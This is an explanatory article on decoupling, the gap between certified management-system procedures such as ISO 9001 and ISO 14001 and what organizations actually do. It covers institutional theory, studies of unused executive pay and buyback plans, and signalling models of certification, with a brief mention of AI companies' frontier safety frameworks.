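# Decoupling between certified safety procedures and actual organizational practice

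## What is certified, who checks it, and what decoupling means

In the study of organizations, decoupling is a lasting gap between an organization's formal structure or stated procedure and what its people do. The idea goes back to the 1970s, when the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations often adopt formal procedures as ceremony. It matters for certificates and published safety rules because the people who rely on them can seldom watch the work. A buyer chooses a supplier based on the supplier's documents, and a regulator with few inspectors often relies on documents too. If the daily work differs from what the documents describe, both know less about it than they think.

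Suppose a software company requires a second engineer to review every risky change before release. Each review has a form for the reviewer's name, the date and the risks considered. In practice, the team releases changes under deadline all week and often fills in the forms on Friday afternoon. The folder of forms is complete whether the reviewer checked a change before release and only wrote it up late, or nobody looked at it until Friday.

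### What the standards require

Suppose this company holds a quality management certificate. The certificate attests that the company conforms to a management system standard, which prescribes processes such as planning, record-keeping, audits and corrections but does not set a required level of performance. The two most common such standards are ISO 9001, for quality, and ISO 14001, for the environment. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes both.

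ISO 14001 and ISO 9001 both have new editions. ISO 14001:2026 was published on April 15, 2026, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. Organizations certified to the 2015 edition have until May 2029 to move to the new one, according to DNV's *New edition of ISO 14001 published*. ISO 9001:2026 followed on September 16. In *ISO 9001 explained*, the certification firm DQS says it expects certificates for the 2015 edition to stay valid until September 30, 2029, though that date was not yet final.

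The final draft of the new ISO 9001, ISO's *Quality management systems* (2026), first requires an organization to work out what affects its quality management, whose requirements matter, and which products and services the system covers. Top management must then set a quality policy that commits the organization to meeting the requirements that apply to it and to continual improvement. The policy must also be "implemented, understood and applied" inside the organization. The organization chooses its own objectives based on the policy. They must be measurable, and the plan for each must name the actions, the resources, the person responsible, the deadline and the way of judging the result. The software company might aim for no more than five faulty releases a quarter, but the draft would also allow it to choose ten.

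The standard requires less paperwork than its reputation suggests. An organization must keep documents "to the extent necessary" to support its processes and to provide evidence that they run as planned. The review form is kept as evidence, so that someone who did not attend the review can conclude that it took place. But an organization can fill in the form without holding the review.

Two further requirements, internal audit and corrective action, are meant to catch such problems. In an internal audit, the organization examines its own work, using its own staff or a hired outsider, and the auditor should have no responsibility for the activity being audited. Corrective action means removing the cause of a failure so that it does not recur. If an internal auditor finds four late forms, completing them repairs only the record. Corrective action would also require finding out why they were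 late and removing the cause. For example, the company may have only one qualified reviewer and release most changes at night.

ISO 14001 applies the same structure to environmental management. An organization works out how its activities affect the environment, lists its legal and voluntary obligations, and adopts a policy that includes preventing pollution. It then sets objectives, runs its processes, audits itself and corrects what it finds. The final draft of the 2026 edition, ISO's *Environmental management systems*, defines a "nonconformity" as a failure to fulfil a requirement, including any additional requirement that the organization has set for its own system. This matters for the software team because a company can choose whether to adopt a strict rule, but once the rule is part of its system, ignoring it is a nonconformity.

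### No level of performance

Neither standard sets a level of performance that organizations must reach. The draft of ISO 14001 states that it sets no specific environmental performance criteria, and its introduction says that two organizations doing similar work can both conform while using different technologies and pursuing different performance goals. One paint factory may release far more solvent per litre of paint than its competitor and hold the same certificate, as long as each runs its system properly and manages its own obligations. The law may separately set a minimum, and the standard requires a commitment to improve, but neither means that all certificate holders have reached a common level.

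The position is much the same for quality. *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001*, a joint statement by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), explains that certification covers an organization's management system, not its products. Customers should be able to expect products that consistently meet requirements, but should not infer that the product is superior or that every item will conform.

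In presenting the 2026 environmental standard, however, ISO describes performance, rather than process, as becoming the "defining measure" and promises a closer link between actions and measurable outcomes. The new edition may well push organizations to show more results. But under the draft's definitions, an organization can measure those results against its own policy and objectives, so it still largely sets the criteria itself.

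This makes measurements of decoupling hard to interpret. The software company could close its gap by reviewing changes on time, but it could also rewrite the rule to allow review within a week of release and very likely still conform. A small gap can therefore mean disciplined work or an undemanding rule, and a company with an ambitious rule may show a larger gap than a careless competitor with a lax one.

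### How many certificates there are

ISO's annual survey counts certificates from accredited certification bodies, according to IAF's *2020 ISO Survey Results Published* (2021), so it leaves out those from unaccredited firms. The most recent year listed in IAF CertSearch's *ISO Survey* is 2024. The figures below come from a certification body's summary of that year's count, Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). One certificate can cover several sites.

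| Standard | Subject | Certificates | Sites | Certificates in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001 | Quality | 1,474,118 | 2,321,640 | 651,851 |
| ISO 14001 | Environment | 676,232 | 1,176,389 | 381,019 |
| ISO 45001 | Health and safety at work | 542,527 | 941,546 | 355,480 |

China accounts for about 44% of ISO 9001 certificates and nearly two thirds of ISO 45001 certificates. The ISO 9001 total rose by 76% between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, but Kline, in *ISO 9001 Certification Number*, points out that China reported no figures for 2023. Without China, the 2024 total is about 822,000, slightly below the 838,000 in the 2023 survey.

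### Who checks whom, and who pays

ISO writes the standards but does not certify organizations. Outside firms called certification bodies audit an organization against a standard and issue the certificate. According to ISO's guide to ISO 9001, certification is voluntary, and organizations usually seek it because a customer or a government issuing a tender asks for it.

Accreditation bodies, usually one for each country, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, check that certification bodies are competent and follow the international rules for certification. This check is optional, and ISO's *How to become a certification body* describes it as an added level of confidence. Accreditation bodies recognize one another's work, so a certificate issued in Italy can be accepted in Korea. Since January 1, 2026, a single organization, Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026), has done the work that the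 International Accreditation Forum and its counterpart for laboratories used to share. It manages the recognition agreements for the whole field, according to *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, an account of the change by the American accreditation body ANAB.

The software company first decides the scope of the certificate, which may cover the whole firm or only one department. A customer who does not read the scope can easily think the certificate covers more than it does. Auditors from the certification body then read the documents, interview staff and look at a selection of records. If they find enough evidence of conformity, the company receives a certificate that is valid for three years. Brand Compliance's *What is a certification cycle?* describes a surveillance audit in each of the next two years, then a fuller recertification audit before the three years are up.

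The auditor and the client normally agree on the dates of these visits in advance. Short-notice visits are an exception, for instance after a complaint. The software team therefore knows which week the auditor will open the folder of forms. The client also appoints a guide to assist the auditors on site.

If the auditor notices the late forms, the consequences depend on how serious they look. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2015), which sets the rules for certification bodies, classifies a nonconformity as major if it leaves the system unable to achieve its intended results, and minor otherwise. One late form would probably be minor. Several that break the same rule could point to a systemic failure, and the auditor could then treat them together as a major nonconformity.

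The certified organization pays the certification body, and certification bodies generally pay fees to the accreditation body that assesses them. The customer who relies on the certificate usually pays neither. ISO acknowledges that a certification body's revenue comes from the client it judges and that this is a potential threat to its impartiality. The rules require the certification body to identify such conflicts, show how it reduces them and record the risk that remains. In March 2026, European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, considered the case of certification bodies that issued one-year certificates, partly to make sure that clients paid for the next visit. It ruled that the certificate must show the three-year certification cycle.

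Under the same rules, certification is still supposed to demonstrate that a management system conforms to the standard, can consistently achieve the organization's stated policy and objectives, and is "effectively implemented". The last claim is about practice, so if the software team habitually reviews changes after release, the certificate is wrong on that point, however good the forms look. The rules also state that any audit rests on samples and cannot guarantee full conformity, and that the client remains responsible for results. How much a sampled, announced audit can miss is an empirical question.

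### The safety relatives

Several safety instruments use or borrow from this design. OHSAS 18001, first published in 1999 by a group led by British standards-makers, applied the management-system approach to workplace health and safety. ISO 45001 replaced it in 2018. Certified organizations must identify hazards, assess and reduce the risks, and involve workers in doing so, but the standard sets no maximum injury rate.

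A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Operators of offshore platforms and nuclear plants write them, typically for a regulator who can accept or reject the argument. Unlike a management system certificate, which concerns how an organization runs itself, a safety case must support a conclusion about a particular installation.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the management-system approach to artificial intelligence. It requires organizations that build or use AI systems to adopt an AI policy, assess the risks, and consider how those systems affect individuals and society. A certificate covers how the organization manages AI, not the safety of any individual model.

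### What counts as decoupling

The late review forms are a case of policy-practice decoupling, because the company has adopted a procedure on paper that its people do not follow in daily work. Researchers on certification often describe the same contrast as symbolic versus substantive implementation. Symbolic implementation means holding a certificate without using the certified practices consistently in daily operations, while substantive implementation means using them routinely. Few organizations are entirely one or the other. The software team, for example, may review database changes faithfully but neglect to review changes to the user interface.

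The engineers could also follow the rule exactly and gain little from it. Suppose a second engineer reads every risky change before release, but has ten minutes for two thousand lines of code and almost never finds a fault. This is means-ends decoupling, in which people follow the procedure but it does little for its intended goal. It is harder to detect than late reviews, which can be found by comparing the dates on the forms with the release log. Showing that punctual reviews are useless requires evidence about the faults they miss. Conversely, if the reviewers study each change before release but don't write it up until Friday, the team has broken its record-keeping rule, though the software may be no worse.

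Decoupling differs from fraud because it requires no forgery and often no intention to deceive. In the plainest kind of fraud, the certificate itself is fake. IAF (2024) reported that the team running its certificate database detects an estimated 20,000 fakes a year, at a time when the database held about half of the world's 2.4 million certificates. The software engineers, by contrast, may put Friday's true date on every form and keep the forms in a folder that nobody compares with the release log. If they start backdating the forms so that an auditor will believe the reviews came first, they are committing fraud by falsifying records to hide a habit they already had.

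Unlike decoupling, ordinary error does not persist. A reviewer who misses one change in a busy month, and catches up when a colleague notices, has made a mistake within a working procedure. No exact number of mistakes turns error into decoupling, but a reasonable test is whether the people involved have come to expect the departure from procedure and plan around it, as a team does when it sets aside Friday afternoon to fill in the week's forms.

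Open non-compliance means breaking a rule without pretending to follow it. The team leader might tell management and the auditor that urgent fixes go out without review, and the company might then record an exception, change the rule or give up the certificate. The decision may be dangerous, and customers may dislike it, but they can see it and respond. Under decoupling, the rule stays in force on paper and outsiders still rely on it.

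How common is this gap among organizations that hold certificates or publish safety procedures? Is it caused by pressure to look respectable, weak checking, or rules that do not fit the work? Does it occur at AI companies? Several publish frontier safety frameworks, which are their own rules for testing their most capable models and for responding if those models prove dangerous. Like the software team's review rule, these frameworks are promises about work that outsiders mostly cannot see.

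## The view that formal procedures are adopted as ceremony

The oldest explanation of such gaps is that organizations adopt formal procedures because other people expect to see them. Meyer and Rowan (1977) developed it in *Institutionalized Organizations* in response to researchers who went inside organizations and kept finding rules that people often broke, decisions that nobody carried out and inspections too vague to coordinate anything. Most theorists of the time, drawing on Max Weber, held that departments, job titles and written rules spread because they are the most effective way to coordinate complicated work. But if formal structure often fails to control the work, its usefulness for control cannot fully explain why there is so much of it.

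### From shared beliefs to decoupling

The argument begins with rational myths, which are widely shared beliefs that some structure is the proper technical means to a goal. People hold these beliefs whether or not anyone has shown that the structure works, though the beliefs can be true. A safety department may well prevent accidents, but a company without one looks negligent to courts, insurers and its own workers even if nobody has checked whether it has more accidents. One of Meyer and Rowan's examples is the No Smoking sign, which a company needs to avoid a charge of negligence, whether or not anyone enforces it.

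Meyer and Rowan's third proposition is that organizations gain legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival when they build procedures that society regards as legitimate into their formal structure. They hold that this gain does not depend on whether the procedures improve the work. Loans and investments become easier to obtain, and when a plan fails, managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure. Even econometric forecasts that no one reads, understands or believes can help reassure investors. A supplier that obtains an ISO 9001 certificate because its customers require one is consistent with this view, although certification could also improve its work.

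The adopted rules may not fit the work, because rules that a whole society recognizes have to be general, while the work varies with local and sometimes unique conditions. A mandated curriculum may not suit the pupils in a particular class. In the software company with the Friday forms, the rule that a second engineer must review every risky change can be followed only if a second engineer is awake when the change goes out. Rules also come from different sources and contradict one another. Everyone from the national government to the individual teacher may claim to decide what a school teaches.

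Meyer and Rowan consider four responses to these conflicts and find each only a partial solution. An organization could refuse the ceremonial requirements and present itself as simply efficient, but it may be unable to document its efficiency, and it would lose a source of support. It could follow the rules rigidly and cut itself off from outside dealings, but its members and customers would eventually lose patience with its inability to manage those dealings. It could cynically admit that its structure does not fit the work, but this would destroy the legitimacy that the structure was meant to provide. Finally, it could promise reform, but this would imply that its present structure is improper.

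Such organizations are left with decoupling, which means separating their formal structure from their activities, and the parts of the structure from one another. According to the fourth proposition, they do this because attempts to control the work lead to conflict and reduce their legitimacy. Managers delegate work to professionals and do not watch it closely. They keep goals vague or define them by category, so that a hospital's job is to treat patients, whether or not it cures them. They also avoid data on results. Hospitals try to ignore cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement. They still carry out inspections, but as a ceremony. People coordinate the actual work informally, and the organization comes to value those who can get things done in violation of the rules.

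This arrangement could not last if everyone checked. Meyer and Rowan think it is sustained by a "logic of confidence and good faith", in which people assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly and tactfully overlook signs to the contrary. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees also accept credentials at face value, because trust makes for a more stable relationship than inspection does. Inspection also expresses doubt publicly and lowers morale. Meyer and Rowan's sixth proposition is therefore that such organizations try to minimize inspection by both their own managers and outsiders.

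### Where the gaps should appear

Some organizations need ceremony much more than others, and Meyer and Rowan place them on a continuum according to how easily outsiders can judge what they produce. A customer or a government can examine each car that a factory makes and even discredit it in law, for example, but it is much harder to do that to a high school graduate. At one end of the continuum are organizations that use routine, well-understood methods to make something customers can inspect. Their survival depends largely on efficiency, so they watch the work closely and organize around technical problems. At the other end are organizations with variable methods and output that is hard to appraise, among which Meyer and Rowan count schools, government bureaucracies, and research and development units. These organizations survive on the confidence that a proper structure inspires.

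The theory therefore predicts wide gaps between procedure and practice where output is hard to judge and support depends on looking proper, and narrow gaps where customers can measure what they get. It should also apply to parts of a firm, such as research units and safety departments. A chemical plant can test its product every hour, but it cannot as easily test its precautions against an explosion, because a year without one may reflect care or luck. If the theory is right, the plant should follow its quality procedures more closely than its procedures for preventing rare disasters. The theory would also predict wide gaps at AI companies, because they do research and write safety rules for events that mostly have not happened yet.

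Meyer and Rowan warn that the technical nature of an organization's output does not fix its place on the continuum, because people can redefine the output. In their account, American schools once produced specific training judged by strict criteria of efficiency, and came to produce vaguely defined services judged by certification. That history is plausible, but redefinition makes the continuum weaker as a predictor, because a researcher who finds a gap can conclude afterwards that the output must have been hard to judge. A fair test has to place the organizations on the continuum before anyone looks for gaps.

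### Imitation, hypocrisy and auditing

Meyer and Rowan explain why a procedure can be worth having on paper. DiMaggio and Powell, in *The iron cage revisited* (1983, reprinted 2000), asked how organizations across an industry come to have the same procedures, and proposed three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from those with power over an organization, such as a state that passes a law. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* (Boxenbaum and Jonsson, 2017), a review of four decades of research, gives the example of buyers who require ISO certification from their suppliers. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. Managers who do not know what works copy organizations that seem successful. Normative pressure comes mainly from professions, whose members learn the same ideas of proper practice in training and carry them from one employer to the next. The resulting similarity between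 organizations is called isomorphism.

The kind of pressure that leads an organization to adopt a procedure probably affects how seriously people take it. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite research in which organizations decoupled more often under strong coercion, and more often still when they distrusted whoever was applying it. Professional norms may well have the opposite effect, since an engineer who believes in code review is likely to do it even when no one is checking.

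The Swedish organization theorist Nils Brunsson focused on organizations that face contradictory demands. As Boxenbaum and Jonsson summarize his account, an organization can meet some demands by talk, others by decisions and others by action, and the three need not agree. He calls this organizational hypocrisy. Brunsson and his colleague Johan Olsen studied a radical reform at Swedish Rail that managers expected to cause near chaos. The railway formally carried out the reform, but train operations hardly changed and the supervisors who ran the trains hardly noticed. The operating departments cooperated willingly because the reform did not affect their work. Peer Fiss and Edward Zajac concluded that the firms that proclaim a strategic change most fervently are those that do not implement it. A company's emphatic statement about its procedures is therefore weak evidence that it follows them.

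In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power extended this suspicion to auditing. He argued that auditing had spread through British public life well before there was any proof that it worked, and that auditors increasingly examined an organization's own control systems instead of the work itself. The audits behind ISO certificates are largely of this kind. Power described two ways such audits can fail. One is decoupling, in which the organization sets up a compliance office that satisfies the auditors without affecting how everyone else works. The other is colonization, in which people reshape their work around whatever an auditor can check. Practice then matches the documented procedures, so a study that looked only for gaps between the two would miss the damage.

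### Pay plans and share buybacks

Meyer and Rowan offered propositions rather than systematic data, and for years most of the evidence on decoupling came from case studies. The first large samples were of big American companies. In the 1980s investors pressed these companies to tie chief executives' pay to long-term performance. Many boards responded by announcing long-term incentive plans, but a plan does not affect pay until the board makes awards under it. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, followed 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades and found that a substantial number adopted plans and then used them little or not at all. This was more common where the chief executive was powerful and where the company had been performing badly. Late adopters also seemed more interested in appearances than early adopters.

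*The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) later measured how adopting a plan without using it affected a company's share price. It examined 408 companies, which adopted 197 new plans between 1985 and 1991. In 102 cases the company announced no awards. Every company that made awards did so at the time of adoption, so the unused plans were not just delayed. The researchers then compared each company's share price around the day it mailed the announcement to shareholders with the share prices of companies of similar risk.

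| Extra share-price gain | Plans used | Plans not used |
|---|---|---|
| Over two days | 1.85% | 2.13% |
| Over about a year | 1.59% | 1.96% |

The differences between the columns are not statistically significant. The wording companies used mattered more, as the two-day gain for an unused plan was 2.83% when the company explained that the plan would align the chief executive's interests with those of shareholders, and 1.37% without that explanation. Unused plans also protected the chief executive. Companies with an unused plan were less likely to bring more outsiders onto the board, and their odds of replacing the chief executive as board chair were a little under half those of companies with no plan.

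This is close to what Meyer and Rowan's third proposition predicts, since the companies' share prices gained from plans they did not carry out. But investors who read that a board had adopted a plan could not know that no awards would follow, and may reasonably have allowed for some chance of them. In that case, the gain reflected a mistaken forecast rather than indifference to practice. The gain had not faded a year later, which counts against this reading, though many other things affect a share price over a year.

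Share buybacks provided a second test. A board that adopts a buyback plan authorizes the company to buy a certain number of its own shares, which returns cash to shareholders, but the plan sets no date. In *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, Westphal and Zajac (2001) studied 412 companies. These companies adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with only 148 in the previous five years. Over the five years after each adoption, the companies bought an average of 9% of the available shares a year.

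They measured a chief executive's power over the board with an index of four items: whether the same person also chaired the board, how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined since the chief executive took office, and how much stock the directors owned. Companies with more powerful chief executives bought back less stock. Companies also bought back less if their directors sat on the boards of other firms with unfulfilled plans, or if the company had earlier left a pay plan unused. These last two patterns were stronger where the chief executive was powerful. Executives apparently learn that announcing a plan can be enough, and those with sufficient power then announce plans without fully carrying them out.

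The buyback study adds a cause largely missing from the 1977 account, in which decoupling protects an organization's work from unsuitable rules. Here it protects the chief executive's control over cash that shareholders want returned. The measured effect of power is small, however. In the main model, a chief executive one standard deviation more powerful than average was associated with buybacks about 0.4 percentage points lower a year, compared with an average of 9%. Power over the board helps to explain why some companies leave plans unfulfilled, but other factors must account for most of the variation.

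Neither kind of plan is much like a safety procedure. A company that announces a buyback and buys nothing has broken no rule, and only a few people at the top decide whether to carry it out. Westphal and Zajac themselves say that these plans do not directly concern the company's technical core. Their studies give good reason to think that organizations can benefit from policies they do not carry out, but little evidence of how often operators skip checklists.

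### Whether the theory requires deceit

Meyer and Rowan write that the confidence ceremony generates is "in no way fraudulent", and may even be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts when the official rules do not suit the task. They add that employees who believe in the organization make things work behind the scenes. They take no position on whether decoupled organizations are less effective in the long run.

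Later writers have often described decoupling as more deliberate. Boxenbaum and Jonsson say that in its original sense it is a conscious disconnect between structure and practice, and add that organizations which decouple must avoid close inspection or be exposed as frauds. The executives in the buyback study seem to fit this description, since people who have seen it done on other boards presumably know what they are doing. However, share registers and proxy statements record what companies did, not what they intended. A company may have meant to buy back shares until a price war or a lawsuit used up the money. Westphal and Zajac reply that such accidents are random and should not become more common when the chief executive is powerful. This is a fair defence of the overall pattern, but it does not establish intent in any particular company.

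The theory does not require deceit, although some cases involve it. A customer who relies on the certificate faces much the same danger either way, but the remedy differs. In the software company, the manager trusts the engineers, the engineers mean to catch up on Friday, and nobody compares the forms with the release log, so penalties for lying would change little.

Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, objected that if people take a structure for granted as necessary, they should act on it. If they know that it is only for show, they no longer take it for granted, and the theory loses its distinctive feature. It then looks much like resource dependence theory, which holds that organizations do what satisfies whoever controls their money and supplies. Tolbert and Zucker also found it an "unanswered riddle" how a structure could keep its symbolic value once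 people widely knew that it had little effect on behavior.

One reply is that the people who believe in the procedure may not be the ones who know what happens in practice. The engineers know about the Friday forms, but the customer does not. A survey of security analysts suggests another answer for cases where outsiders also have doubts. *Pluralistic ignorance and the persistence of positive analyst reactions* reports that analysts had private reservations about whether buyback plans reflected well on the companies that adopted them, but underestimated how many other analysts shared those reservations. Analysts who often talked with other analysts made this mistake less. A symbol can therefore keep its value even when few people believe in it, as long as they think others do.

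The value of the symbol also seems to change as shared beliefs change. Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008) reports another finding by Zajac and Westphal, that investors' reaction to buyback announcements turned from negative to positive in the mid-1980s, as ideas about good corporate practice were shifting. The timing fits the theory, though much else in American finance was changing then.

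Sometimes people start to use the formal structure, which resolves the contradiction. Boxenbaum and Jonsson describe research by the sociologist Lauren Edelman on American employers that responded to equal-opportunity law by creating offices and policies that were initially for show. The people hired to staff the offices tried to do the job anyway, and in time practice changed. This is a problem for Meyer and Rowan's view that decoupling is a stable solution. It also means that researchers who visit the same organization in its first and tenth certified years may honestly disagree about it.

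### Whether evidence could refute it

Boxenbaum and Jonsson conclude that after three decades of research it was still hard to say how far the evidence supported the idea of isomorphism, because researchers had not agreed on what was supposed to become similar or how to measure it. For example, Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge found a great deal of isomorphism among public organizations in the United Kingdom when they measured compliance with outside pressure, but much less when they measured convergence on a common practice. Boxenbaum and Jonsson ask for more work to make the claim falsifiable.

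Decoupling is similarly hard to test, because Meyer and Rowan expect organizations in the same industry to have similar formal structures and diverse practices. Suppose ten factories hold the same certificate, and four follow their procedures closely, three follow them in part and three hardly at all. A defender of the theory can count the last six as decoupling and the first four as part of the expected diversity. Olivier Boiral's interviews inside certified organizations found a wide range of practice, so the problem applies to real cases.

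This range of behavior among certified firms is by itself only weak evidence for or against the theory. Any account in which a certificate does not fully determine behavior predicts some variety, including the simple view that most firms try sincerely and some follow the procedures badly. The range does count against two cruder claims, that certificates are nearly always ceremonial and that a certificate guarantees the practice.

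Defenders can reply that the theory predicts which organizations will have the gaps, and that these predictions could be proved wrong. Some have held up reasonably well. In the pay-plan studies, late adopters and companies with powerful chief executives were more likely to leave plans unused. But Boxenbaum and Jonsson report that Kennedy and Fiss found desires for both efficiency and legitimacy among early and late adopters alike, which conflicts with the usual account that early adopters want efficiency and late adopters want legitimacy.

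The evidence on outside pressure is also mixed. In the buyback study, companies carried out less of their plans when pension funds and other large institutions held more of their stock, even though these shareholders were best placed to check. Westphal and Zajac suggest that such investors care about the formal signs of good governance and find it hard to sell their shares, which makes them susceptible to symbolic policies. By contrast, Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite a survey of 302 senior financial executives in which strong pressure from customers, suppliers and shareholders was associated with less decoupling of ethics codes from strategic decisions. A theory that explains both results after the fact should also predict which kinds of pressure lead organizations to adopt policies only as ceremony.

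Meyer and Rowan suggested that researchers could test whether banks lend more to firms whose plans include econometric projections, or whether managers in more ceremonial settings spend less time coordinating work. It would seriously undermine the theory if approved structures brought no extra support, or if gaps between structure and practice were just as wide where customers can measure the output. It also matters how common decoupling is, and Tolbert and Zucker pointed out in 1994 that nobody knew whether organizations regularly decoupled structure from practice. The pay-plan research has since found a rate of just over half, but for a policy that costs very little to announce. Tolbert and Zucker also doubted that formal structures are generally so cheap. An ISO certificate requires audits, records and staff time every year, and a firm that has already paid for these has some reason to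 use the procedures.

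## The view that certification disciplines work and signals quality

Supporters of certification think this expense has benefits. The audits and records may make an organization run better. They may also cost a badly run organization more than a well-run one, in which case buyers can infer something from the certificate about how well an organization is run. Either claim could be true without the other, though people often conflate them. *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States*, a study of listed manufacturers, notes that some observers consider the ISO 9000 family of standards, which includes ISO 9001, too generic to improve performance but still see certification as a signal of good management.

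### How the standards are meant to discipline work

Plan-do-check-act is the sequence of setting objectives, doing the work, measuring the results and correcting faults. The 2026 edition of ISO 14001 describes it as a cycle that organizations repeat to keep improving. ISO 9001 uses the same method, according to the American Society for Quality (ASQ).

At the software company, a proper check would expose the Friday forms. The company might then train another reviewer, and the next check would show whether that helped.

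Supporters also argue that certification gives safety and quality staff standing they would otherwise lack. Without it, a safety officer who objects that a production manager skips inspections is just one colleague complaining about another, and the production manager usually has the more urgent deadline. A certified system puts responsibilities in writing, lets the officer record a nonconformity that someone must answer, and requires top management to consider audit results at regular reviews. The production manager also knows that an outside auditor may find the same fault and that customers may require the certificate.

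Certification sometimes brings in more of these staff. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) reports that the healthcare companies Baxter and Eli Lilly hired people to handle the paperwork and management requirements of ISO 14001. People hired to do paperwork may not make anything safer, though the equal-opportunity officers in Lauren Edelman's research did eventually change practice.

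A certified organization has agreed to inspect itself and to let outside auditors in every year. Meyer and Rowan expected nearly the opposite, that organizations would protect themselves by avoiding inspection. The inspections may still be ceremonial, but that is harder to keep up when an auditor can ask an engineer how a specific recent change was reviewed.

### What a buyer can learn from a certificate

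The signalling argument begins with the economist George Akerlof's example of used cars. When only sellers know which cars are good, buyers will not pay extra for a car that is merely said to be good, so owners of good cars withdraw them from the market. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, apply this to companies choosing suppliers and add that the problem continues after the contract is signed. Ford could not observe whether the tire maker Bridgestone-Firestone was keeping up its process controls. When quality management broke down during a strike at one plant, the plant made faulty tires, and both companies suffered severe losses.

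A certificate could help buyers identify good suppliers in the same way that a college diploma can help employers identify productive workers. Michael Spence showed in 1973 that a diploma can do this even if college teaches nothing useful. College must be more expensive or more difficult for less productive people, and the extra pay for graduates must make it worthwhile for productive people but not for the others. Similarly, a certificate separates good suppliers from bad ones if earning it is worth the expense for good suppliers but not for bad ones.

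If firms certify to inform buyers, they should do so more often when buyers know little about them. King and colleagues tested this on 7,899 American manufacturing facilities between 1995 and 2001. Facilities farther from their likely buyers were more likely to obtain ISO 14001 certificates. So were facilities in industries that exported more, though this result was somewhat less consistent. Neither factor predicted whether a facility had an environmental management system. This suggests that firms adopt the practices for other reasons and certify to show them to people who cannot visit. However, Meyer and Rowan would also expect firms to aim certificates at outsiders, and the two accounts differ over whether outsiders learn anything true from them.

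### A worked example

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a certificate is worth 100 to any site because of the contracts it brings. Putting the required practices into daily use costs a well-run site 40, since it already does most of them, and a badly run site 150. The well-run site would gain 60 by certifying and the badly run site would lose 50, so only the well-run site certifies and buyers can rely on the certificate.

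Now suppose that a site can buy a paper system for 60, consisting of a consultant's manual, a set of forms and someone to fill them in before each audit. The well-run site doesn't buy it, because the real system costs that site less. But the badly run site gains 40 by buying it. Both sites now have certificates, so the customer cannot tell them apart.

Auditing can restore the signal. Let p be the probability that an auditor detects the paper system, and suppose that detection costs the site 200 in total, including lost contracts. Faking then costs 60 + 200p on average, which exceeds 100 once p is above 0.2. An auditor who catches one paper system in four therefore deters the badly run site, and an auditor who catches one in ten does not. In general, faking stops paying when

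p > (V − F) / D

where V is the value of the certificate, F is the cost of the paper system and D is the cost of being caught. With V at 100 and F at 60, the required probability depends on D as follows.

| Cost of being caught (D) | Faking stops paying when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 30 | Never |
| 50 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 0.1 |

Supporters and critics of certification can accept this model but disagree about p and the penalty. A supporter may believe that auditors spot a third of paper systems and that a site caught with one loses its main customers. A critic may reply that sites choose and pay their auditors, know when they are coming and usually get time to correct what they find. If a site that is caught only has to redo the paperwork, at a cost of 30, it still gains by faking even when the auditor always notices. The model alone cannot settle this dispute, but research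 on what auditors detect bears on it.

A certificate can keep some value even when p, the chance of detection, is too low to deter all faking. Suppose that a well-run supplier is worth 100 more to buyers than a badly run one, that there are plenty of badly run sites, and that buyers know roughly what share of certified suppliers have only paper systems. Suppose also that faking costs 60 when there is no detection. Once the share reaches 40%, a certificate is worth only 60, so no more badly run sites certify. If p is 0.1, faking costs 80 on average, and the share settles at 20%, where a certificate is worth 80.

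The signalling model therefore predicts that when auditing is weak, some certified systems will be real and others will exist only on paper, much as Meyer and Rowan's theory does. But certification would no longer be a reliable signal if too many systems existed only on paper, and King and colleagues accept that their theory fails if decoupling becomes too frequent.

### Certified firms as a club

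Certified sites also affect one another, because buyers judge them all by the same certificate. Potoski and Prakash therefore treat voluntary standards as clubs, applying a theory the economist James Buchanan proposed in 1965. A club provides something that members can share without using it up and that outsiders cannot have. For ISO 14001, this is the standard's reputation. A firm could adopt the same practices on its own, and might save money by doing so, but it could not claim the reputation. In exchange, members bear the costs of practices that benefit the public, for instance through cleaner air or better compliance with the law.

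Such a club has to attract enough members and then keep them to the standard. A member that neglects the required practices saves the cost of following them, while the other members bear most of the damage to the club's reputation, so the club needs monitoring. Potoski and Prakash conjecture that outside audits deter deliberate shirking, and that the management system helps firms that break environmental rules out of ignorance. Audits may also reassure honest members that the others are doing their part.

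Potoski and Prakash draw part of their evidence for ISO 14001's reputation from interviews with nine American regulators and the managers of three certified plants. A Wisconsin official called ISO 14001 the "gold standard" among programs of its kind, but said that very few regulators would give a certified plant an automatic pass. One manager flew an ISO 14001 flag outside the plant. Only one of the three managers described certification as a signal to consumers. Potoski and Prakash also found that certified facilities complied better with air-pollution law, though they had no direct evidence of why.

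The economists van 't Veld and Kotchen (2010), in *Green Clubs*, turned the idea into a formal model. All the firms in it are alike, so any of them may be tempted to cheat, and the club's only punishment is expulsion. An expelled firm loses its future profits from membership, so expulsion deters cheating only if those profits are large enough. The condition is

yearly profit of an honest member ≥ [(1 − δ)(1 − q) / q] × yearly saving from cheating

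where q is the chance of detection each year and δ is the value a firm puts today on a dollar it will receive next year. Suppose, again only for illustration, that δ is 0.9 and that cheating saves 40 a year. If q is 0.2, an honest member must earn at least 16 a year from membership. If q is 0.1 it must earn 36, and if q is 0.05 it must earn 76. A club with weak monitoring can therefore keep its members honest, but only if membership is very profitable.

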